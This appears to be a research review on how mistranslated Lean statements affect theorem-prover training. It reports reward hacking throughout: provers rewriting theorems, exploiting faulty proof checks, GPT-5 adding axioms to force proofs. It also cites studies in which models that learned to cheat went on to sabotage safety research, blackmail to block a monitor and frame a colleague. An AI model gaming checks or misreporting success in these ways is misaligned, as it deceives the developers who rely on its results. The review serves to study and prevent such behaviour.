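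The formal version assigns both formulas to f and leaves g unconstrained. Polu acknowledged that this is much easier than the original, but it is also vacuous. At x = 0 the first formula gives f(0) = b and the second gives f(0) = a, so a = b, which contradicts the hypothesis that they differ. The hypotheses would therefore prove any conclusion, including a + b = 7.

The prover found this contradiction. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes the proof, which begins with contraposition, turning the goal into showing that f(x) ≠ ax + b for some x. It then proposes x = 0 and finishes by simplifying. OpenAI presented the proof as an example of chaining several non-trivial reasoning steps, and in a way it is one. The prover practised two useful techniques, contraposition and choosing a suitable value, but it got no practice in composing functions or factoring,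 which the problem was meant to require.

The published proof has nine tactics, some of which only rearrange the statement. A filter based only on proof length would have kept the statement, so proof length is not a reliable sign of whether a statement is sound.

### Weakened statements with consistent hypotheses

A test for contradictions can't detect a weakened statement whose hypotheses are consistent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. A problem asks how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formalizer dropped the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so 6 is provable as well as the correct answer, 3.

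Xin and colleagues call another of their translations "semantically faithful and effective", but it contains such an error. The problem concerns two functions, F and f, defined by binomial coefficients. The Lean version ends by claiming that there is a number m such that, if F(m) has a certain value, then m = k. Choosing m = k makes this true whatever F is, so the binomial coefficients are irrelevant. The problem needs "there is an m such that ... and ...", but the translation uses "there is an m such that if ... then ...", which is usually trivial because any m that fails the condition will do.

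*Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, includes a checklist of eleven suspicious patterns. Among them are a theorem that concludes only True, a claim that some x equals itself, and a central concept defined as True. The last is harder to spot because the theorem itself can look normal.

A more general test is to change the original problem so that it becomes wrong, translate it again, and check whether a prover can still prove it. *FaithformBench* (2026) does this for individual steps of mathematical reasoning. A proof of the altered version suggests that the translation left out whatever made the step wrong. Like the search for a proof of False, this test depends on the prover's strength, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that the translation is faithful.

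### Why easy statements are overrepresented among proofs

Suppose 20 of every 100 statements are weakened and 80 are faithful, and the prover proves 90% of the weakened ones (18) and 30% of the faithful ones (24). Weakened statements then make up 18 of the 42 proved statements, or 43%, although they were 20% of the original set.

More generally, if a share w of the statements is weakened, and the prover proves a share p of those and a share q of the faithful ones, the weakened share of the proved set is

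wp / (wp + (1 − w)q).

The skew depends on the ratio of p to q. If the prover solves only 5% of the faithful problems, the weakened share rises to 82%. If it solves 60%, the share falls to 27%. The skew is therefore likely to be worst early in training and on collections of hard problems. Vacuous statements with obvious contradictions have the same effect.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues tested translations from three open formalizers on problems with a single correct answer, so a formal statement that lets a prover establish two different answers must be unfaithful. Their provers established at least one candidate answer for 46% of the translations and two different answers for 5.4%, or about 12% of those proved. The true share of unfaithful translations is probably higher, because an unfaithful statement can still allow only one answer, or the provers can fail to prove the second.

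On harder problem sets, the provers succeeded less often, and a larger share of their successes involved flawed statements. The calculation above predicts this pattern, but so does the paper's simpler suggestion that harder problems are harder to translate. Researchers would need the pass rates of faithful and unfaithful statements from the same problem set to separate the two explanations.

A small audit in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found a much larger share. Of 314 proved statements, 22.9% just said that something equals itself. Others stated a true fact but left out the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement said only that there is a number greater than 125 and equal to 129. The paper estimates that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful, based on one person's check of 45 examples. The statements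 came from a system for judging answers, so a prover's training set could look quite different.

### One proof per statement

The way developers select proofs can make the skew worse or better. *Goedel-Prover* makes 16 attempts at each statement and keeps one successful proof, chosen at random. In the example above, weakened statements would still supply 43% of the proofs, because each proved statement counts once. Keeping every successful proof would raise that share to 82% if the prover succeeded in 12 of 16 attempts at each weakened statement it proved and in 2 of 16 at each faithful one.

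Reducing the weight of mastered problems does more to lower the share of weakened statements. Suppose the prover now solves 15 of the 18 weakened statements and 6 of the 24 faithful ones every time. If those drop out, 3 weakened and 18 faithful statements remain, and the weakened share falls to 14%. AlphaProof's weighting comes close to dropping mastered problems, but statements with a loophole that the prover finds only sometimes keep their full weight.

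*REAL-Prover* (2025) describes a related approach in which each new version of the prover attempts statements that the previous version failed to solve. This saves search time on easy statements, but their earlier proofs stay in the training data.

The share of weakened statements in the training data can also overstate their influence. Many training methods average the error over tokens, the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes, so a long proof counts for more than a short one. If 43% of the proofs are for weakened statements and have 20 tokens each, while proofs of faithful statements have 300, the weakened statements account for only about 5% of the tokens. Most of this difference would disappear if the prover reasoned at length before writing even a trivial proof.

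### Useful practice and possible harm

Looking for contradictions is an ordinary part of proving theorems. To show that no fraction squares to 2, a prover assumes that one does and derives a contradiction. Case analysis also often produces impossible cases. If a theorem assumes n ≥ 1 and the prover splits the proof into n = 0 and n > 0, it has to close the first case by showing that n = 0 conflicts with n ≥ 1.

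For a prover that works one tactic at a time, a contradictory case from a sensible case split can look exactly like a vacuous statement. AlphaProof's network receives only the current assumptions and goal, which don't show whether a contradiction came from the case split or from a formalizer's mistake. Either way, the right move is to prove the goal from the contradiction. Vacuous statements are riskier for a prover that writes whole proofs, because it can learn to search for contradictions before trying anything else.

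Checking the premises can also reveal a badly posed problem. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model that uses a solver to test whether logical formulas can all be true together. In a puzzle of twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the model found that the premises ruled out both a claim and its negation. It then tested the premises alone to confirm that they were inconsistent. The paper includes two such transcripts but doesn't report how often the model does this.

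*Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a similar success with a translated problem from NuminaMath. The formal statement involved four different primes, but its conditions allowed only 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17 instead of the expected 190. The prover found the conflict and proved the statement's negation. The statement was therefore false, although the paper describes its premises as contradictory. Contradictory premises would have made the original statement provable and its negation unprovable. A prover that can distinguish false statements from ones with contradictory premises is useful for repairing a dataset.

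Trivial proofs may harm training by taking up space in a batch that could have held proofs the prover would learn more from. The closest measurement is Xin and colleagues' comparison of high-rated and low-rated statements. Since the ratings were meant to remove overly simple statements, some of the 4.5-point gap may reflect this displacement, but the paper doesn't report how many of the low-rated statements were weakened.

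Proof lengths don't settle the question either. *BFS-Prover* (2025) reports that its proofs tended to lengthen over successive rounds of expert iteration, which suggests that easy statements did not stop the prover from progressing to harder ones. In Polu and colleagues' experiment on Mathlib, the average proof length fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0 while the number of proved theorems rose from 17,390 to 19,476. Their search favoured short proofs, so the fall isn't evidence of damage. Neither experiment compared training with and without flawed statements.

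The other possible harm is that the prover learns to check hypotheses for flaws first. On a faithful problem, this uses up attempts that could have gone to an ordinary proof. Suppose each ordinary attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success. Eight such attempts solve the problem about 66% of the time, but if the prover uses one of them to look for a contradiction that isn't there, this drops to 61%. The loss is modest, but it would grow with the number of attempts diverted.

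None of these papers measures whether training on vacuous statements creates this habit. Developers could start by running the placeholder test on the proofs from each training round to see whether a growing share ignore the conclusion. They would then need to check how often the prover looks for contradictions in faithful statements, because it could get better at finding real contradictions without searching more often where none exist.

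## Does training teach provers to look for loopholes?

A prover can earn reward without doing the intended mathematics in three ways, only one of which requires a mistranslated statement. If it is given the extreme value theorem with the quantifiers swapped, it can prove the statement as written by choosing x = y. If it is given the faithful version, it can state and prove the swapped version instead. It can also keep the faithful version and submit an invalid proof that the checking software wrongly accepts.

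Proving a flawed statement is a task error, because Lean correctly accepts the proof. Swapping the theorem or getting an invalid proof accepted is a reward error, because the prover gets credit for a formal statement it hasn't proved. Better translations would leave fewer flawed statements to exploit, but a prover could still swap out sound statements or get invalid proofs accepted. Researchers call all of these "reward hacking", so a report of reward hacking may have nothing to do with misformalized data.

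### What Goedel-Prover's shortcuts were

*Goedel-Prover* reports that further training made its prover overfit to "shortcuts", which the paper relates to reward hacking. The shortcuts were habits of proof writing, not flaws in the statements.

The team trained copies of the finished prover in two ways. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a correct and an incorrect proof of the same statement and makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one. The team used about 30,000 statements for DPO, each of which the prover had proved in one to four of 16 attempts. The second was GRPO, with a reward of 8 for each verified proof and −8 for each failure.

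Both methods made the prover overuse the Lean commands `try`, which runs a tactic and carries on even if it fails, and `all_goals`, which runs a tactic on every open goal. In one typical output, for a miniF2F problem about the digits of a large number, the DPO model combines the two to run about ten standard tactics in a row, and the choice of tactics appears to depend little on the goals.

| Further training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | Average proof length | Average uses of `try` |
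|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 62.7% | 298 | 1.50 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 486 | 10.89 |
| DPO favouring short proofs | 59.8% | 63.1% | 308 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 355 | 5.16 |

These habits don't depend on a flaw in the statement. A proof that runs ten tactics and succeeds with one is valid, and it would earn the same reward on a faithful statement. But the habits could lead a prover to exploit flaws by accident. The tactics in the printed example include `contradiction` and `linarith`, which can close any goal when they find conflicting hypotheses, so a prover that runs them routinely will prove some vacuous statements this way.

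The further-trained models also gained less from extra attempts. Going from 32 to 3,200 attempts added 5.2 points for the original prover, 4.3 after DPO and 2.6 after GRPO. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning makes a prover's attempts less varied. That fits the results better than its other suggestion, the overused commands, which probably aren't the main cause. When the team favoured short proofs during DPO, the prover used `try` less often than the original did, yet the extra attempts added only 3.3 points. Ordinary DPO produced the most `try` commands and also the best score at 3,200 attempts.

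A separate experiment on time limits shows that training readily adapts to a grading rule. When a proof that timed out earned 0 instead of −8, 4.5% of the trained prover's test proofs timed out. The share was 1.7% when a timeout counted as a failure and 0.8% when it earned −16.

Provers do prove flawed statements, but they can do so without having learned to look for flaws. The Goedel-Prover team first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a set of 644 Putnam problems, then dropped one after learning that its formal statement was wrong. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that translates logic puzzles into formulas and tries to prove each claim before its negation. In 41 of the 52 cases where it wrongly changed an answer, the translated premises contradicted each other, which made both the claim and its negation provable. The system marked the claim as true because it tried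 the claim first.

### Changing the statement

*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a prover rewrites the theorem in its prompt. GAR trains two models together. One combines two existing problems into a harder one, written in ordinary language, and a formalizer translates it into Lean. The other, the prover, reads both versions and makes 16 attempts. Its output includes the theorem as well as the proof, so it can write down an easier theorem.

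The experiment started from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. Without a penalty for changing statements, the modification rate rose from 43% at step 0 to 60% at step 2 and 74% at step 4. With a penalty, it stayed below 40%.

These are the percentages of theorems that at least one of the 16 proofs changed. If every proof had the same independent chance of changing the theorem, a rate of 74% would mean that about 8% of proofs did so, up from 3.4% at step 0. If the changes cluster on particular theorems, the share of proofs is higher. Either way, the behaviour became much more common within a few steps.

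The prover was already changing 43% of theorems at least once when the experiment began, so GAR didn't create this behavior. Wang and colleagues attribute it to earlier training on long reasoning, which teaches a model to reconsider and correct its own work. A model may simplify the problem while reasoning about it and then prove the simplified version.

Changing a statement can also be right. *Ax-Prover*, for example, replaced the unprovable problem about four primes with its negation, which it then proved. Wang and colleagues worried that banning all changes would suppress self-correction, so they only halved the reward for a proof that changed the theorem.

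Because of the way GRPO scales rewards, halving the reward for an attempt that changes the theorem has no effect unless another attempt succeeds without changing it. Suppose a mistranslation has made a theorem false. Fifteen attempts fail and earn zero, and one changes the theorem and earns 0.5 instead of 1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also halved, so the successful attempt has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, with or without the penalty.

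False statements normally drop out of GRPO because every attempt fails. If the prover can get any reward by rewriting them, they stay in, and rewriting is the only behaviour rewarded on them. Misformalized data may therefore encourage rewriting, although rewriting can also arise without it. The published rates don't show how often this happened, because they combine changes to false theorems with changes to sound ones. Some of the rise may also come from harder problems. In the full version of GAR, the original prover's success rate on newly generated theorems fell from 29% to 8% over the same number of steps, and a prover has more to gain from simplifying a theorem it can't prove.

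Developers can avoid crediting proofs of changed theorems by comparing the theorem in the output with the one in the prompt. Wang and colleagues count any proof with a changed theorem as wrong when they test their provers on benchmarks. This comparison doesn't catch mistranslations, because a flawed theorem still matches the prompt if the prover copies it unchanged.

### Invalid proofs that pass the checks

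*LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a prover that learned to get invalid proofs accepted. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the pass rate on training problems surged. The team found that its software compared the target theorem with the original but left gaps elsewhere that the prover was exploiting. They repaired the checks and resumed training from step 80. To compare the two versions of the training, they tested a model from each on 1,024 training problems.

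| Proofs out of 1,024 that passed | Trained with faulty checks (step 100) | Trained with repaired checks (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's basic check | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also the comparison of theorems | 999 | 702 |
| Also the repaired checks | 286 | 499 |

With the faulty checks, 713 of the 999 apparent successes (71%) were not acceptable proofs. Repairing the checks reduced this to 203 of 702 (29%). The model trained with the faulty checks also produced far fewer acceptable proofs (286, compared with 499). It may have lost some proving skill, or it may have stopped attempting real proofs once a trick worked almost everywhere.

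The fault was in the checks, so faithful statements would have been just as vulnerable. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) mentions another case, in which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a flaw in one version of Lean's software. AlphaProof guards against some failures of this kind by doing a final recheck of each proof with the standard Lean program.

The surge also shows why this problem is easier to notice than the exploitation of flawed statements. A trick that works on any theorem can push the pass rate towards 100% within a few steps, whereas exploiting contradictory hypotheses can raise it by at most the share of statements that contain a contradiction the prover can find. If that share is 5%, the pass rate would rise by at most five percentage points, which could easily look like ordinary progress.

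### Does exploiting flawed tasks spread?

Experiments outside theorem proving suggest that a few exploits in the training data can have a large effect. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle was in one file and the test of the answer in another, and the model could edit both. It could cheat by changing the target, which resembles changing a theorem, or by disabling the test, which resembles fooling a proof checker.

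Six of eight models did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% cheated. When reinforcement learning resumed, two of the models reached cheating rates above 80%, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. The cheating also carried over to other programming tasks, such as those in the HumanEval benchmark.

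The cheating examples got into the data because the team kept every solution that passed the test. Expert iteration selects proofs in the same way, so it also keeps proofs that exploit flawed statements. The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. A model that learned to cheat on its own always changed the target, while one trained on the examples almost always disabled the test. A prover trained on many proofs from contradictory hypotheses might similarly learn to exploit contradictions.

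The 1.2% figure can't serve as a threshold for how many flawed statements a prover's training data can safely contain. Disabling the test works on every puzzle, so reinforcement learning can amplify it until the model does little else, but a contradiction in one formal statement doesn't help a prover with a sound one.

More worryingly, a model trained to exploit tasks may also behave badly in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in that study that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* also cites *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained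 on examples of cheating at harmless tasks misbehaved elsewhere.

Others have found the effect less reliable. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the prompt described the possible cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. In the runs with the most serious examples, it averaged only 4% to 6.4% across the tests, although one model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 27% of trials of one scenario. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed very little.

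Jose and Stastny's own experiment comes closer to misformalization, because the tasks were wrong. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. An honest solution would fail, just as an honest attempt to prove a false statement does. The prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway, and the model learned to cheat almost every time. It also became more likely to misbehave in other settings, including one where it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

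In other runs, the prompt also told the model that its "only goal is to pass the tests" and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for wider misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never cheated. Passing faulty tests was apparently not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour, which also depended on how the model interpreted what it was doing.

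In the coding experiments, the model could tell that it was defeating the purpose of the task because it had read what the program was supposed to do. AlphaProof's network sees only Lean's current assumptions and goals, so deriving a goal from conflicting assumptions is a correct solution to the only task it has. This is similar to the case where the model was told that passing the tests was the only goal, except that for AlphaProof it is literally true. AlphaProof's network also outputs only tactics and a numerical estimate that guides the search, so it cannot engage in behavior such as blackmail.

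The reassurance is weaker for a prover built from a general language model. Such a model may recognize a famous theorem and notice that a hypothesis is missing, even if the prompt contains only Lean code. GAR's prover also reads the problem in ordinary language, which states what the formalizer was trying to express. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained for conversation, coding and tool use as well as proofs, so any wider change in its behaviour could show up in those other tasks.

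It is also unclear whether reassuring the model reliably prevents the wider effect. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. A general model's existing associations with cheating may affect its behaviour more than anything its developers tell it later.

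### Would a prover attack sound statements?

Researchers have directly observed provers changing theorems and getting invalid proofs accepted. But the claim that flawed statements teach a prover to look for flaws in sound ones is an inference, drawn mainly from how rewards work and from experiments with code. The tests in *Goedel-Prover*, *GAR* and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* don't address this claim, because none of them compares how a prover treats sound hypotheses before and after training on flawed statements.

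A simple calculation shows when such a habit could pay. Suppose a share v of statements has contradictory hypotheses. On each attempt, the prover must either look for a contradiction, which succeeds with probability a on those statements, or try an ordinary proof, which succeeds with probability b on the others. If it can't tell the two kinds of statement apart, looking for a contradiction earns more reward on average when

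va > (1 − v)b.

With v = 5% and a = 90%, this holds only when b is below about 4.7%. On statements of moderate difficulty, a prover that always looked for contradictions would do much worse than one that always tried ordinary proofs. On statements so hard that ordinary attempts succeed 2% of the time, looking for contradictions would succeed more often.

Real provers don't have to choose so strictly between looking for loopholes and attempting an ordinary proof. A prover that reasons at length can briefly check the hypotheses first, using little extra compute. It may also learn which statements look suspicious and check only those, which would be a useful skill.

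The training method should also affect whether provers learn to look for contradictions. If an attempt fails because the prover searched for a contradiction in a sound statement, and another attempt in the same group succeeds, GRPO makes the failed attempt less likely. Expert iteration discards failed attempts, so it doesn't discourage the search. The habit therefore seems most likely to form in expert iteration on hard problems with many badly translated statements, or in GRPO when most groups contain no ordinary proof.

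Testing whether provers have learned to look for loopholes requires records of failed attempts and of the reasoning that precedes successful proofs, which developers may not keep. A prover that looks for a contradiction in a sound statement will not find one, so the search would not appear in any proof Lean accepts.

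## What changes when the prover reads the original problem or helps write the statement?

AlphaProof's network isn't given the original problem, so it never has to choose between what the problem asks and what Lean will accept. Many recent provers do, because their prompts contain both the original problem and the Lean version. Some developers also use proof success to determine which translations a formalizer learns to write.

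### Provers that read the original problem

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) prints two example prompts for its prover, both with the competition problem in English as a comment above the Lean theorem. The model reads the comment, but Lean ignores it, so the English can't affect whether Lean accepts a given proof. One of the prompts also has the model write a detailed proof plan in ordinary mathematical prose before the Lean code. With such plans, the largest version solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@32, compared with 73.8% without them. Both prompts include the English problem, so the gain comes from planning and doesn't show how much reading the original helps.

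*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a prover, trained from a 72-billion-parameter language model, that also receives the original problem as a comment above the formal statement and reasons from it. Leanabell-Prover-V2 and the prover in *GAR* read both versions too. The argument that mistranslations are harmless assumes that the prover works from the formal statement alone, but none of these provers does.

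Suppose the English problem is to prove that a function attains its maximum, but the Lean version has "minimum" instead. Six of eight attempts try to prove the English version and fail, while two prove the Lean version. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to disregard the English when the two conflict. This is the right behavior for a system whose job is to prove Lean statements, so an altered statement probably does little harm.

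Weakened and vacuous statements are more worrying. The model can compare the original hard theorem with a Lean version that requires almost no proof, and it earns the reward by proving the easy version. This is closer to the earlier programming experiments with faulty tests, whose wider effects depended on how the model interpreted the task. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2's prompts, the instruction is to complete the Lean code, which arguably makes the formal statement the real task. But neither paper measures what the prover does when the two versions don't match.

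Early in reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues also penalized proofs that omitted planned lemmas, because proofs often diverged from their plans. This penalty may have discouraged some loophole proofs, since a proof that derives the goal from contradictory hypotheses doesn't need the planned lemmas. The protection is limited, because the model writes the plan itself and could write one that uses the contradiction.

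The Kimina-Prover team looked for the problem more directly. Their formalizer kept making mistakes that a language-model judge could not catch, so after reinforcement learning they had a judge check whether proofs had merely exploited a mistake in the formalization. This check can clean up the data for later training, but it can't undo rewards the prover has already received.

### When an easy translation earns a reward

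In the setups discussed so far, the formal statements are final before the prover sees them. If training also rewards the formalizer when proofs succeed, the system can get more reward by making the statements easier to prove.

*Mathesis* gives an example of a formalization that assumes what it should prove. The original problem defines a sequence by an equation involving its partial sums and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic (consecutive terms differ by a constant). Kimina's formalizer listed "the sequence is arithmetic" as a hypothesis, so the proof only has to repeat it. This is a task error in a fixed training set, but it becomes a reward error if the formalizer is rewarded when the proof passes, because the system then gets credit for solving a problem it made trivial.

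A prover can do the same thing even if it controls only a small part of the statement. Some systems leave the answer blank for the prover to fill in. Lin, Zhang and colleagues point out that a prover asked to find all real x with x² = 4 can answer "the set of x with x² = 4". Lean accepts this even though it only restates the question, and reinforcement learning then rewards the trick. They let their prover propose new answers only when all the candidates it was given are integers or decimals, so it can't copy the condition into the blank.

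Retraining a formalizer on the translations that get proved can quickly increase the share that are weakened. Suppose 5% of its translations are weakened, and the prover proves 90% of those but only 30% of the faithful ones. Each round of retraining then triples the ratio of weakened to faithful translations, so the weakened share rises from 5% to 14%, then 32%, then 59%. This assumes that the formalizer reproduces the mix it was trained on and that the prover's success rates stay fixed.

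Developers usually add a judge to reject unfaithful translations. If the judge accepts a share a of the faithful translations and b of the weakened ones, and the prover proves shares q and p of them, the ratio of weakened to faithful translations changes each round by a factor of

(p/q) · (b/a).

The weakened share falls only if this factor is below 1. With the pass rates above, the judge must accept faithful translations more than three times as often as weakened ones. On harder problems, where the prover proves only 5% of the faithful translations, the judge must accept faithful translations more than 18 times as often as weakened ones.

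### Mathesis trains a formalizer on proof success

*Mathesis* first trained its formalizer with reinforcement learning, giving one point for a translation that Lean could read and one for a translation that a language model judged faithful. It then sampled several translations of each problem, discarded those that failed either check, and gave the rest to a prover. Direct preference optimization then trained the formalizer to favour translations that the prover proved over those it failed to prove.

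The table shows how often four provers succeeded, with 32 attempts, on 488 proof problems from China's university entrance examination, the Gaokao.

| Prover | Human statements | Formalizer before training on proof success | Formalizer after training on proof success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 12.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B, no plan) | 15.2% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
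| Mathesis-Prover | 13.7% | 15.6% | 18.0% |

After this training, all four provers succeeded more often on the machine's statements than on the human ones. On miniF2F, no prover did better on the machine's statements, and the 7B Kimina-Prover did equally well on both.

The paper suggests two explanations for the Gaokao result. The human-written statements spell out every premise, such as the domain of each function, in a style that provers may rarely see in training. Some of the machine's statements may also have been wrong, because the automatic scorer that checked them was right about only 94% of those it accepted. The scorer accepted at least one of six translations for about 346 problems (71%). If 6% of those were wrong, about 21 problems would be affected. Mathesis-Prover proved about 88 of the machine's statements and 67 of the human ones, a difference of about 21. Scoring errors could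 explain the whole difference, but only if nearly all the wrong statements were provable.

Training on proof success also raised the share of translations that the scorer accepted on the first try, from 45% to 50% on the Gaokao problems and from 69% to 79% on miniF2F. This is evidence that the translations did not generally become more trivial, although it depends on the same scorer, which makes mistakes. Some translations still ended in a theorem whose only conclusion was True, and a few passed the scorer because the problem's conditions and conclusion appeared elsewhere in the statement. The developers excluded these from the results. Kimina's formalizer produced them too, so training on proof success may not have caused them.

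A translation can be easier to prove without being less faithful. *FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) shows that statements which a language model judges faithful to the same problem can differ greatly in how often a prover succeeds within 64 attempts. Its system searches for many such statements by building on earlier ones, then gives them all to the prover. It proved more theorems than a system that generated each statement afresh. Some of the preference for provable translations in *Mathesis* may therefore reflect better Lean style, such as a more convenient way to write a sum. *FormalEvolve* trains no model, but it shows that proof success can be a useful way to choose among translations if the judge has already removed the unfaithful ones.

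### How reliable are the judges?

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) measured how often judges miss errors. The system writes a formalization, checks it with Lean and several language-model judges, and revises it up to five times. One judge compares each formal statement with its source. People who checked its verdicts found that it had accepted 73.3% of the unfaithful statements on ProofNet but only 9.8% on miniF2F. It rejected only 0.6% of the faithful statements on ProofNet and 5.3% on miniF2F.

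With these figures and the invented pass rates of 90% and 30%, the ratio of weakened to faithful translations would change by a factor of about 2.2 per round on ProofNet and about 0.3 on miniF2F. The same judge could therefore let weakened translations outnumber faithful ones in university mathematics while removing them from competition problems. The calculation overstates the danger because it treats all unfaithful statements as weakened, when some would be false and impossible to prove.

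The system can also overrule a judge's warning. A revision replaces the current draft if Lean now accepts it or if it has fewer kinds of error, even when the judges find new problems. On ProofNet and miniF2F, Xu and colleagues traced five revisions that lost the meaning of the source. The system kept three of them because Lean's result had improved, although the judges had warned about two of those three. The judges missed the problem in the remaining two revisions.

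Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. In the three that improved Lean's result, the revision replaced a draft that Lean had not yet fully accepted, so the system didn't lose a finished, correct formalization. Overall, revision raised the share of correct formalizations in the samples that people checked, from 52% to 60% on ProofNet and from 60% to 76% on miniF2F. Xu and colleagues did not train the model on these outcomes, but a training reward that prioritized Lean's result over the judges' verdicts would favour the same harmful revisions.

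Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, argue that a formalizer rewarded by an evaluator will learn to write unfaithful statements if the evaluator accepts them, and will learn less than it could if the evaluator rejects valid rewordings. They don't train a formalizer to test this, but they show how easily an evaluator can make mistakes.

One common evaluator compares a translation with a trusted formal version by trying to prove each from the other. As with Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness, any two theorems can pass, even "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". This evaluator gets worse as provers improve, because a stronger prover can prove more unrelated pairs equivalent. Under two of four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements with different meanings.

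The method in *SemantEq* restricts which steps a proof may use to get from one statement to the other. It allows logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations or equivalences from the library, changes of variables, and simple weakening steps such as dropping one of two conclusions. A program then inspects the finished proof. With the best prompt, the method accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and 330 of 407 equivalent ones. The restriction keeps unrelated theorems from passing as equivalent, but a formalizer trained with this check would get no reward for valid rewordings that the check rejects, which were 19% of the equivalent pairs in this test. The method also needs a trusted formal version of each problem, which most large training collections lack.

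### Do models game translations without being trained to?

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would distort a translation to make a proof work. They used 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms, state the conclusion as a theorem and prove it, or report that they couldn't.

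When one response did all of this, the researchers found no systematic gaming. In some runs, they told the model which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, but it usually still reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A language model judged that 95 of 124 wrong answers came from faithful translations. The hint may have had some effect, since unfaithful translations accounted for 34.7% of the wrong answers with it and 16.0% without it, but these are only 17 and 12 cases.

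The results changed when the model had to translate the problem first and then prove it without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. It assumed the conclusion in 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first step.

One problem shows both behaviours. The premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The premises don't directly connect winning in a place with winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that treating Tokyo as the event would "make the theorem trivial", then treated it that way and answered "true". GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to prove the conclusion and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain",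 apparently because it recognized that the axiom wasn't legitimate.

Comparing the code from the two steps catches GPT-5's added axioms but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. The language-model judge also missed some changes of meaning, so the true rate of gaming could be higher than the study found.

Kim and colleagues didn't train the models, so their results show only the behavior that reinforcement learning would start from. GPT-5 added axioms on 88 problems, and on 73 of those it did so in only some of the three runs. GRPO learns from this kind of variation between runs. If a developer rewarded every proof that Lean accepted, the runs with added axioms would often score higher than the honest failures. Checking that the axioms are unchanged would remove that reward, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning to mistranslate the premises.

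### What research on wrong rewards implies

Some experiments suggest that models can learn even from very poor rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, with different kinds of reward. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for matching incorrect labels, and 29.1 points with correct rewards. The random and incorrect rewards often failed to improve models from other families. The researchers linked the gains to the Qwen model's existing habit of working through problems by writing code, which became more common during training.

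Correct labels left in the data may explain the gains from incorrect labels, as *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues. But the random-reward result still matters for provers because *Kimina-Prover Preview* and *Mathesis* both started from Qwen models. If training can improve a Qwen model by bringing out skills it already has, a rising score doesn't show that the particular training statements were useful.

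These experiments are also a poor guide to joint training, because random rewards don't depend on what the model writes. A formalizer rewarded when proofs succeed can cause the error itself by writing an easier statement, which is more like the case of the faulty grader that accepted any answer containing "python".

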